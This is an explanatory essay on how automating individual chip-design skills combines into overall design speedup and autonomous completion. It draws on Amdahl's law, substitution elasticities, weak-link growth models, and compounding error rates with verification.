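# How the automation of single skills adds up to the automation of complex machine design

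## Machine design as a bundle of skills

Machine design turns a purpose into a description exact enough for a factory to build from. Designing a complex machine, such as a computer chip together with its software, takes many different abilities, and computers took over some of these long before others. Design might speed up steadily as computers take over each ability, or it might change little until they take over the last one and then speed up suddenly. Which of these happens matters to anyone who forecasts the automation of a job by splitting it into skills, and it also bears on one of the oldest arguments about advanced AI.

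That argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

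The deduction still holds if design is thirty activities rather than one, because Good's ultraintelligent machine has by definition mastered them all. But the period before that machine exists looks different, because machines can have half of the skills for decades while people do the rest. Good expected a similar division of work. He thought that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and machines working closely together, with machines better at routine calculation and people better at imagination. He added that a large part of imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, which suggests that the division of work can change.

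Designing a chip is a *composite task*, meaning that it requires several different skills. A *sub-skill* is one of these skills that machines can take over separately. Its *time share* is the fraction of the original working time spent on it, and the *bottleneck skill* is the sub-skill that currently limits the whole task most.

### One chip, from idea to factory

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) compares a chip project to a relay race with thirteen legs, from a blank whiteboard to volume production. Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software engineers use to design chips. Suppose a company wants a processor for running AI models in data centres.

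In the first stage, planning and architecture, architects start with a market need and targets for performance, power, silicon area, cost and delivery date. They produce a specification with a block diagram, the instructions the chip will execute, the sizes of its internal memories and an area budget for each team. They weigh conflicting goals using judgement drawn from rough simulations and the post-mortems of earlier projects. Simulation exposes some of their mistakes, but others stay hidden until engineers test the detailed design, and a wrong guess about the market shows only when the product fails to sell.

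Designers then turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what a digital circuit does in each clock cycle. It resembles a computer program, except that the designer has to think about many actions happening at once on a shared clock. Wong and colleagues estimate that only about 20 to 30% of this code is new in most modern chips. The rest comes from earlier projects or from suppliers who license ready-made blocks such as memory controllers. A program called a linter flags coding mistakes without running the design, but it can't check whether the code does what the designer intended.

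*Verification* is the work of showing that a design meets its specification before the factory makes it. Its inputs are the RTL and the specification, and its outputs are a corrected design and evidence that the design works. In simulation, a test program feeds the design millions of random but legal inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Intel ran a billion tests of 10,000 instructions each on its Pentium 4 processor. In formal verification, a proof engine either proves that a stated property holds for every possible input or returns a counterexample. Proof is stronger evidence than simulation, but the engines run out of capacity on large blocks, so teams prove what they can and simulate the rest.

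The skill in verifying a chip design is thinking of situations the designer forgot. Most test cases go quickly, but the last tenth can take weeks of work on individual tests. If the team never thinks of a scenario, the error may stay hidden until the finished chip malfunctions.

Programmers have to start before the chip is finished. They load the RTL onto an emulator, a large array of reprogrammable chips that runs the design about a thousand times faster than simulation, and use it to write and test the firmware, drivers and operating system support. An error typically shows up as a crash or a wrong result, and the programmer has to work out whether the code or the circuit is at fault.

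In synthesis, software converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The engineer sets the limits on timing, area and power and has to know how to steer the software to meet them. A second program then proves that the netlist and the RTL behave identically, which catches any error that the synthesis software introduced.

Placing and wiring turn the netlist into a layout, the exact geometry of every layer of the chip. This step also uses the factory's design kit, a package of rules and measurements for its manufacturing process. Engineers decide where the large blocks go and how power reaches them, which takes spatial judgement and long experience with the tools. Software then positions millions of gates and routes the wires. A poor arrangement usually results in congested wiring and slow signal paths.

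The layout next goes through a set of final checks called signoff, which produces a list of violations. One check tests whether every signal arrives on time across the expected range of voltages and temperatures, and another tests whether every transistor gets enough voltage. Others compare the wiring with the netlist and the shapes with the factory's rules, whose manuals can exceed a thousand pages. Software does most of the checking, but engineers have to repair each violation without causing another.

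The chip also needs a package that protects it, connects it to a circuit board and lets its heat escape. Package designers start from the silicon's limits on heat, power and data traffic, and they need physics and mechanical engineering more than logic. Simulations reveal some errors, and stress tests on hot, packaged chips reveal others. Large processors now combine several pieces of silicon, so architects have to settle much of the package design early. Intel's Ponte Vecchio, a graphics processor with 47 active pieces made with five manufacturing processes, ran years late and missed its performance targets by a wide margin.

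Errors are very expensive to fix after *tape-out*, the handing of the finished layout to the factory. A tape-out typically costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months to yield a chip, with no guarantee that the chip works, according to TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025). Unlike a software company, which can send out a patch, a chip company may need new masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern. One set for a 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026).

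Most chip projects have to revise the design after the first silicon. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported success with their first silicon, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical figure at around 30%, though a change in how the survey recruits respondents makes that comparison less reliable. Logic errors remain a major cause of failure, and respondents also reported problems with firmware, power, clocking and timing.

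### How a late check undoes early work

The design stages overlap, and problems found in later stages send designers back to earlier ones. Timing is the clearest example. A signal has to leave one register, a small memory that holds its value for a clock cycle, pass through a series of gates and reach the next register before the clock ticks again. At 5 GHz it has 0.2 nanoseconds to do this, and the slowest path on the chip sets the limit for all the others. While the design exists only as RTL, designers can only estimate how long the wires will be, and on advanced processes the wires cause more of the delay than the gates. Timing failures therefore tend to appear after placement and wiring, long after someone wrote the RTL that caused them.

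Engineers try local repairs first, such as a stronger gate or a slight shift in when the clock signal arrives. If those are not enough, a designer must rewrite the RTL, for instance by spreading one calculation over two clock cycles. This changes the circuit's cycle-by-cycle behavior, so engineers must repeat verification, synthesis, the equivalence proof, layout and signoff. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) calls this sort of last-minute change the most expensive and painful part of human chip design, because it undoes finished work and may introduce new bugs.

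Loops also make time shares a less reliable guide to how much time automation would save. Some of the hours recorded as RTL work are caused by a bad layout, so a better layout tool would also save RTL time. A tool that writes RTL instantly would save less than RTL's time share suggests if people still had to recheck each revision.

### What a project costs

Krishna and colleagues report that bringing a leading-edge chip design to market costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. They work for Verkor, which builds AI agents for chip design and so has a commercial interest in making conventional design look slow and expensive. *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (Palma, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2022), a more independent study by Boston Consulting Group and the US chip industry's trade association, gives a similar cost: $542 million for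 a design on the 5-nanometre process of 2020, up from $29 million on the leading process of 2006.

The $542 million is probably too high. It matches a 2018 estimate by the consultancy IBS, and Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* points out that IBS had by then cut its figures for older processes by between 40% and two thirds. A similar cut would bring the figure for the 5-nanometre chip down to about $280 million. Such estimates also assume that everything is designed from scratch, which no real project does. At the low end, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* reports that startups have built chips on a 7-nanometre process for $50 million to $75 million, including software. Hundreds of millions is fair for a large leading-edge chip, and SiliconANGLE (2025) gave an estimate of $500 million for OpenAI's first one.

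An executive at the design-software firm Ansys told Semiconductor Engineering that a new Apple chip takes 18 months and hundreds of designers. Shilov (2026) reports in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that the OpenAI chip, Jalapeño, had a development cycle of only nine months.

### Three measures of the same progress

There are three ways to measure how far such a project has been automated. *Hours saved* is the fraction of the original human working time that the project no longer needs. *Assisted speed* is how much faster a team finishes the whole project when machines do what they can and people do the rest. *Autonomous completion* is how often machines finish the whole project acceptably without people doing any of the work.

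OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is an example of assisted speed. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI used AI in the design and cut typical development timelines in half. This does not show how many hours of work AI saved, because hiring more people can also shorten development, and OpenAI worked with Broadcom, an experienced chip designer. Verkor's agent is an example of autonomous completion. It turned a 219-word requirements document into the layout of a small processor in 12 hours, although one success is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

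Suppose a project requires ten sub-skills, which people exercise one after another and which each take the same amount of time. Each year machines master one more sub-skill and from then on do that part almost instantly. Hours saved rises by a tenth of the original work every year. Assisted speed barely rises at first, because nine tenths of the work remains after the first year. Each later step removes a larger share of the remaining work, and the ninth halves it, so the project runs twice as fast as it did a year earlier. Autonomous completion stays at zero for nine years, because a chip that is complete except for its timing cannot go to the factory, and then jumps in the tenth year.

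So three observers could watch the same ten events and report steady progress, accelerating progress and a sudden break, and all would be right. In real cases, machines usually become reliable at a skill gradually, which makes the final jump less abrupt, and the gaps between skills are unlikely to be equal. The pattern also depends heavily on the *difficulty spread*, which is how far apart the sub-skills become automatable, in time or in required AI capability. If all ten became automatable within a month, even hours saved would look like a jump.

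### Who decides what counts as one skill

The number ten in that example was arbitrary, and so is the number in any real list. Palma and colleagues divide hardware design into four major stages and do not count verification among them. Krishna and colleagues name seven steps, and Wong and colleagues name thirteen. One of the thirteen, physical design, includes synthesis, floorplanning, power planning, placement, routing and several more steps, and placement has a rough phase and a detailed one. Cheng and colleagues instead treated the design of a processor as a single search for a logical function that fits examples of inputs and outputs. Their program found one in under five hours, while a comparable human design took about 5,000 person-hours. Its output was circuit logic, which ordinary design tools could then develop further, so the search covered only part of the work in the longer lists.

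Dividing design work into more skills tends to make its automation look smoother, because each skill automated is a smaller part of the whole. A skill's share of the work also depends on where the boundaries are drawn. Verification takes up to 70% of project effort in Wong and colleagues' account and roughly half of project time in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). In the IBS estimate that Shilov reports in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, verification accounts for $154 million, about a fifth of the total. These sources measure effort, time and money respectively, and the IBS total also includes $314 million of software. Without software, verification makes up more than a third of the IBS total.

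A list of sub-skills can also be too short. Skills that share a name are often not interchangeable. Palma and colleagues compare designers of different kinds of chip to architects of family houses and of skyscrapers, so an AI system that writes good RTL for small processors may not do so for large ones. Some of the work also belongs to no single stage. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a product can fail when hardware, firmware and real workloads are combined, even if every block is correct and every test complete. Making the parts work together is therefore a separate sub-skill, and forecasters who leave it off their list will tend to date full automation too early.

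## How faster parts add up to a faster whole

In the example of ten skills, hours saved rose steadily, while assisted speed rose slowly at first and then quickly. This pattern follows from Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. The same reasoning applies to any job made of parts.

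### Amdahl's law

Call the original duration of a project 1. A skill with time share f takes up f of that duration, and if machines make the skill s times faster, it takes f/s. Adding up all the skills gives the new duration, and the speed of the whole project is one divided by that sum:

speed = 1 / Σ (fᵢ / sᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the share of time spent on skill i, sᵢ is the speed-up of that skill, and Σ means the sum over all skills. The formula assumes that the skills are used one after another and that the project needs as much of each as before.

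Speeding up a single skill has diminishing returns for the whole project. If a skill that takes up a fraction f of the project's time became instant, the remaining work would still take 1 − f of the original time, so the project could become at most 1/(1 − f) times faster. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25 to 35% of software development. If both became instant, development would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times faster.

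Software companies have run into this limit. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that after the adoption of autonomous coding agents, commits (saved changes to the code) rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. If coding takes 30% of the time and becomes 2.8 times faster, the overall gain under Amdahl's law is 24%. This is close to the observed 30%, though the comparison is rough because commits count changes, not hours. In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, Mahmood, Bang and colleagues (2026) also describe fast coding with little effect on the full development cycle as "an Amdahl's law effect".

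The law can overestimate the overall speedup, because speeding up one skill sometimes makes more work for the others. One engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. In that data, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes, but review time rose by 91% and their organisations delivered software no faster. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) suggests that gains appear where checking takes little effort and losses where it takes a lot. That is a bad sign for chip design, where checking takes so much of the time.

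Automating skills one after another helps more with each step, whereas speeding up a single skill further and further helps less each time. Suppose machines make the ten equal skills 100 times faster, one at a time. After five, the project takes 0.5 + 0.005 of its original duration, so it runs 2.0 times as fast. After nine, it takes 0.1 + 0.009 and runs 9.2 times as fast, and after the tenth it runs 100 times as fast. The last step multiplies the speed by eleven, although it saves about a tenth of the original hours, just like each step before it.

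The size of that last step depends on how much project time is spent on the last skill to be automated. If that skill is verification, which takes about half of project time, the project runs at twice its original speed just before the last step and then speeds up by another factor of 50. If the skill takes 1% of the time, the project is already 50 times faster than it was originally, and the last step doubles that speed. A forecaster therefore needs to know which skill will be automated last, not just count the skills.

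### When plenty of one thing makes up for too little of another

Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same amount of every skill, but real teams can substitute one skill for another to some extent. If simulation takes almost no time, a team can run far more of it and write fewer formal proofs. Similarly, if layout becomes fast, the team can try a hundred layouts and spend less effort perfecting the RTL.

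The *elasticity of substitution*, written e here, measures how well more of one input can make up for less of another. When e is 0, it can't make up for any. When e is 0.5 and one kind of work becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, a team that wants the best result for its money uses about 5% more of it relative to the other.

To bring this into the formula, suppose that a team has a fixed number of hours and can move them freely between skills. It gets the most done when an extra hour is worth the same everywhere, which happens when the hours spent on skill i are proportional to fᵢsᵢ^(e−1). Putting those hours back into the standard economic formula for combined output gives:

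speed = (Σ fᵢ sᵢ^(e−1))^(1/(e−1))

At e = 0 this is Amdahl's law. With nine of the ten skills automated, the speed is 9.2 at e = 0, 27.7 at e = 0.5 and 63 as e approaches 1. With easier substitution, more of the gain comes before the tenth skill is automated, and the speedup from automating that skill falls from a factor of eleven to 3.6 and then to 1.6.

"Speed" now means the value of the output per hour, and the mix of work in that output may change. At e = 0 the team spends 92% of its time on the one skill left to people. Near e = 1 it spends 10% of its time on that skill and the rest on producing far more of everything else. This can make sense for a country, whose consumers can buy more of whatever has become cheap, but a chip company can't sell a chip with a hundred times more layout work and a tenth of the necessary verification. For the essential skills in a single design, e is probably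 close to zero.

### When people cannot change jobs

All of this assumes that an engineer whose work a machine takes over can help with what remains. If people can't move, each skill keeps its original hours and the formula becomes:

speed = (Σ fᵢ sᵢ^((e−1)/e))^(e/(e−1))

As e approaches zero, the result approaches the speed of the slowest skill, which is the pure "last bottleneck" case. With nine of the ten skills automated, the whole still runs at its original speed, and automating the tenth makes it 100 times faster. Dominic Coey (2026) uses a two-task version of this case, in which output equals the smaller of A, the tasks that AI can perform, and B, the tasks that it can't.

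| Skills automated | e = 0, people move | e = 0.5, people move | e near 1, people move | e = 0, people cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 | 1 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 12.8 | 40 | 1 |
| 9 | 9.2 | 27.7 | 63 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column resembles a company with ten specialised teams, each of which hands its work to the next and then starts on another chip. The company finishes chips only as fast as its slowest team works. If the other nine teams get faster, each chip is finished sooner, but the company might not finish any more chips per year. A layout specialist can't take over verification at short notice, though over several projects the company can retrain people or hire a different mix of specialists.

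When parts of a project run in parallel, speeding up only one of them can save little or no time. The finishing date depends on the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, which project managers call the critical path. Suppose the hardware takes 18 months, the software takes 15 months alongside it, and joint testing takes another three, for 21 in all. Making only the software work 100 times faster saves no time, because the hardware still takes 18 months. Making only the hardware work 100 times faster saves three months, because the software still takes 15. If both are 100 times faster, the project takes a little over three months.

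Few projects fit the last column exactly. Some stages of chip design run in sequence and others overlap, and engineers can often help with work next to their own. Even a little substitution also changes the numbers. At e = 0.5 with no movement of people, the formula gives the Amdahl figures in the first column.

### Why the whole jumps only if a part does

The jump to 100 in every column comes from assuming that machines make the last skill 100 times faster all at once. Suppose instead that the other nine skills are already automated and the last one doubles in speed each year. Under Amdahl's law, the project goes from 9.2 times its original speed to 16.9, then 29, then 47. That is fast, but the project's speed never doubles in a single year.

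For small changes, the growth rate of the whole is a weighted average of the growth rates of the skills. Under Amdahl's law, each skill's weight is its current share of the total time. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the whole never improves faster than the fastest-improving skill. Once one skill takes up 92% of the time, the whole improves at roughly that skill's rate, and a sudden jump in the whole requires a jump in that skill. The other formulas use different weights but lead to the same conclusion.

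When e is below 1 and each skill improves at its own steady rate, progress on the whole slows down, because the slowest-improving skills take up more and more of the time. If two skills initially take equal time, and one doubles in speed each year while the other gets 10% faster, the whole becomes 42% faster in the first year but only 12% faster in the sixth. Economists call this slowdown Baumol's cost disease. The acceleration in the ten-skill example therefore came from the skills changing one after another from human speed to machine speed, and how abruptly they change matters as much as how many there are.

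The rule has an exception when a company changes how it divides up work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues model firms that group tasks into jobs, and find that a small improvement in AI can trigger a reorganisation and a disproportionately large gain in productivity. The formulas above leave out such gains because they assume a fixed list of skills.

### An economy of weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply these ideas to the whole US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They model production as a large set of essential tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The tasks with the lowest output are "weak links" that limit total output.

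Jones and Tonetti's evidence for a low elasticity of substitution between tasks is indirect. Economists have often estimated how easily capital replaces labour, and found elasticities of around 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are an upper limit for substitution between tasks, because they also capture tasks switching from people to machines. They also point out that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3.0% now, although computing power has grown enormously. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

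If AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − c))^(e/(1−e)), where c is the tasks' share of costs and e is the elasticity. This is the formula for people who can't move, with the speed-up set to infinity. Software is about 2% of the economy, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1% at an elasticity of 0.3, and by 2% at 0.5. Making all cognitive labour infinitely productive, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise it by only 18%.

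That last figure assumes that the displaced workers do nothing. If they doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the same model would give a gain of nearly 50%. Jones illustrates weak links with a chain of 20 links, in which making 17 infinitely strong "can have modest effects". If the links began as equal shares of human work and the elasticity were 0.3, output would rise 2.3-fold if no workers moved to the last three links, and 15-fold if everyone could move to them.

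To project growth, Jones and Tonetti had to estimate how quickly machines had taken over tasks from people. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. They combined these estimates with official data on output and incomes, and concluded that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points. They estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950 but existing machines had kept improving, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost.

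These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the lower bound on the gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In their January 2026 draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

The projections add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth is above 6% by 2030 and near 10% by 2040. In this faster case, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows growth in the faster case reaching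 13%.

A simple threshold explains most of the difference between the two. Growth explodes in the model if the yearly improvement of human labour (0.5%) plus 1.43 times the yearly automation rate exceeds the starting growth rate of total output (3%). The 1.43 is 1/(1 − 0.3), where 0.3 is the elasticity. An automation rate of 1.7% puts the sum almost exactly at the threshold, while a rate of 4%, as in computers, puts it at about twice the threshold. So a moderate error in the automation rate could change whether growth in the model eventually explodes, although near the threshold it would accelerate very slowly.

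*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a less technical version of the argument. Computers invert matrices very fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert, and large gains will come only once machines take over the vast majority of such weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) highlights an example from the essay in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2, so Jones seems to have assumed even less room for substitution in that example.

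In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms hand a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the handover itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Productivity therefore doesn't jump at the handover, unlike in the ten-skill example, where each machine arrives 100 times faster than the people it replaces.

For AI in design, the ten-skill version may be more accurate. A company can't use a machine for a skill until the machine does it acceptably, and by then the machine may already be far quicker than people. This happened with Cheng and colleagues' processor-design program. In other cases, engineers check and correct the machine's work for years before they trust it, so the gain comes more gradually.

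### Objections to the slow forecast

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in their model a single stock of ideas drives progress in all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Companies do have an incentive to do this, because scarce work earns the highest returns, but they had the same incentive in the past, and the historical automation rate already includes the results. The objection has force if AI makes it easier than before to direct research at a chosen bottleneck.

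Coey would also add "digital workers" to the model, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment. This helps only if the digital workers can perform the tasks that still need people, so its effect still depends on the automation rate. Coey's suggestion that AI can also make people more productive matters more for design. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does a task, and computers don't make people better at the tasks they still do. But engineers use software in nearly every skill. If AI makes verification engineers steadily more productive long before it replaces them, the last skill speeds up gradually and the final jump is smaller.

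Coey also doubts that decades of data can show how AI will behave, given the past three to five years, and adds that AI may change the research process itself. Coey was responding to the January draft, which projected output only 4% above trend by 2040. The March version appeared 18 days after Coey's post and included the much faster projection based on the computer industry. This partly answers Coey's objection, but the faster projection still relies on historical data and treats all ideas as one stock.

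The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Its author expects robots to match a typical human at general physical labour around the end of this decade. He or she also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. It would still matter if, say, energy became the weak link. But the underlying point is sound, because the slowest part limits the whole, and a part that machines perform may improve much faster than one that people perform. The author thinks Jones's model would produce the faster forecast if given these assumptions about automation. If so, the forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about robots, and the weak-link model can't determine which assumptions are right.

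The pace of automation is also decisive in other models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Yet Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive, so two people with the same timeline for AI can make very different economic forecasts.

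Jones and Tonetti do not seem to have answered either critic directly. In a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) introduces, Jones granted that the weak links in their current model are always people, and that land and natural resources could be weak links too. Asked whether growth would be slow and then suddenly explode, Jones said it would creep up so gradually that it would hardly show for perhaps 75 years.

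### From an economy to a single chip

The 75-year figure does not apply to chip design because it describes an economy full of physical and personal work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten classroom, whereas nearly all chip design happens on computers. Jones expects AI to match the best software engineers at everything they do on a computer within five years, if it does not already. If he is right, many of the skills in chip design would be automated much sooner than the economy as a whole.

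The weak-link structure carries over better to a single project, and in a stricter form. Consumers can buy more of what becomes cheap, but a chip needs every essential skill, so the elasticity of substitution for one project is probably below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy. People also move to other work less easily during an 18-month project than they do in an economy over several decades. Both differences make a late jump more likely in a single project than in GDP.

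GDP can also rise slowly while individual projects change abruptly, because thousands of companies differ in which skill they will automate last and in when they will do it. Slow GDP growth would therefore be weak evidence against a sudden change in chip design.

The estimated gain also depends on whether a task's share is measured in time or money. Jones and Tonetti use shares of income, but in a design project a task's share of the time can differ from its share of the cost. Verification takes about half of the time but accounts for only a fifth of the cost, so if it became instant and free, the project could run about twice as fast but cost only a fifth less.

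Some of the time in a project doesn't depend on designers. Suppose a company takes 24 months to get from the first idea to a working chip, and six of those months are spent in the factory. Even instant design would only cut the total to six months, a fourfold speedup. Jones lists the ASML machines that print circuits onto silicon among the economy's weak links. A company with perfect design software would still have to wait its turn for them.

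## How errors in single steps combine

The formulas for speed assume that finished work is correct. But machines can work fast and still make errors, and one serious error can make a whole chip worthless. Whether machines can complete a design on their own therefore depends on how the errors in separate steps combine.

### Twenty steps that all have to succeed

If a project succeeds only when all n of its steps succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, then the project succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps, a success rate of 90% per step gives the project only a 12% chance of success. A rate of 95% per step gives 36%, 99% gives 82% and 99.9% gives 98%. An improvement from 90% to 99% can therefore look small in tests of single steps, even though it takes whole projects from usually failing to usually succeeding.

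For the success rate of the whole task to rise from 10% to 90%, the error rate per step has to fall roughly 20-fold, which takes between four and five halvings. If errors halved every six months, the rise would take a little over two years. The number of halvings is almost the same for 2,000 steps as for 20, because extra steps delay the rise without making it steeper.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task a machine can complete. A machine that gets each step right with probability p can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. At s = 50%, a machine that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore mean a tenfold increase in the length of task the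 machine can complete.

### An older dispute about sudden abilities

AI researchers have argued about whether such jumps are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models was not enough to predict such abilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, all-or-nothing scores such as exact match jump, while the probabilities the model gives to individual pieces of text improve smoothly. For example, an exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with four correct digits out of five. If the model's accuracy on each digit is p, its score is roughly p⁵, which rises slowly at first and then steeply, even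 if p rises steadily.

Later work found that scoring can't explain every jump. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), rescored two multiple-choice exams using the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the model's training error had fallen below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation. It also argues that partial credit may reward answers that merely resemble the correct one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether scoring explains a jump depends on the task and on whether the score reflects real mastery of it.

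All-or-nothing scoring is often right for machine design, because nobody can sell a processor that adds correctly 95% of the time. A jump in autonomous completion would therefore matter to a chip company even if every underlying skill had improved smoothly. With smooth skills, forecasters could see the jump coming if they measured the steps separately. But the findings of Du and colleagues suggest that a single skill may also improve abruptly, and multiplying the success rates of the steps would then make the overall improvement even more abrupt.

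### What checking adds

So far, any error ruins the project. Now suppose that a checker examines each step, catches a failure with probability d and sends the step back for another attempt. The step can succeed at once, with probability p, or it can fail, get caught and start again. Its final success rate S therefore satisfies S = p + (1 − p)dS, which gives:

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

With p and d both at 0.9, S is 98.9%, and the success rate of a 20-step project rises from 12% to about 80%. Each step takes only 1.1 attempts on average. The table gives the chance that all 20 steps end up correct.

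| Success per attempt | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 1% | under 1% | 15% | 82% |
| 90% | 12% | 34% | 80% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% | over 99% |

When errors are rare, catching half of them does about as much good as making half as many. A good checker can make up for a poor designer. If a designer gets half its steps wrong but a checker catches 99% of the errors, slightly fewer errors remain than if the designer gets 10% wrong and the checker catches 90%. The poor designer does need about two attempts per step.

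This makes verification the most important skill in a long project. In the 80% case, making one of the 20 design steps perfect raises the overall success rate by less than one percentage point, to about 81%. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 instead takes it to 98%, because better checking removes errors from every step. If verification is among the last skills to be automated, the rate of autonomous completion could stay low for years while the other skills improve, and then rise quickly.

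A checker can also reject good work. If it wrongly rejects a tenth of correct steps in the 80% case, the final success rate falls only to 78%, and the main drawback is extra attempts. Missed errors do more damage than false alarms, at least until tape-out, after which another attempt is expensive.

The timing of the check also matters. If the team checks only once, after all 20 steps, the same 90% figures mean that only 12% of passes through the project are free of errors. The team would need almost five passes on average, and the result would be right only 58% of the time. Checking early takes less work, but some chip errors, such as many timing failures, show up only after layout.

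### When errors are not independent

The retry formula holds only if every error has the same chance of being caught and each new attempt starts afresh. Both conditions fail when the designer and the checker make the same mistake. If they misread an ambiguous specification in the same way, the checker will approve the wrong circuit, and another attempt will probably produce the same error. If this happens in one step out of a hundred, a 20-step project can't succeed more than 82% of the time, however good the checking is otherwise. An AI system that writes both the RTL and the tests is especially prone to this problem. Human teams have a version of it too, which may be one reason their first silicon so rarely works.

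Dependence between steps can also raise the overall success rate. If 20 steps each succeed in 90% of projects and all fail in the same ones, for instance because some specifications are much harder than others, the whole design also succeeds in 90% of projects. Multiplying the 20 success rates would give only 12%.

Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary pairing words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but the models' accuracy on each step fell as it went on. To find out why, the researchers put false totals into the record of earlier steps. The more errors the record contained, the more the models made, and this was also true of larger models. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current systems.

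### Do long tasks fail at a constant rate?

Real work doesn't divide into 20 equal steps, but its length can be measured in time instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Ord used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related research. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would complete a quarter of all 16-hour tasks.

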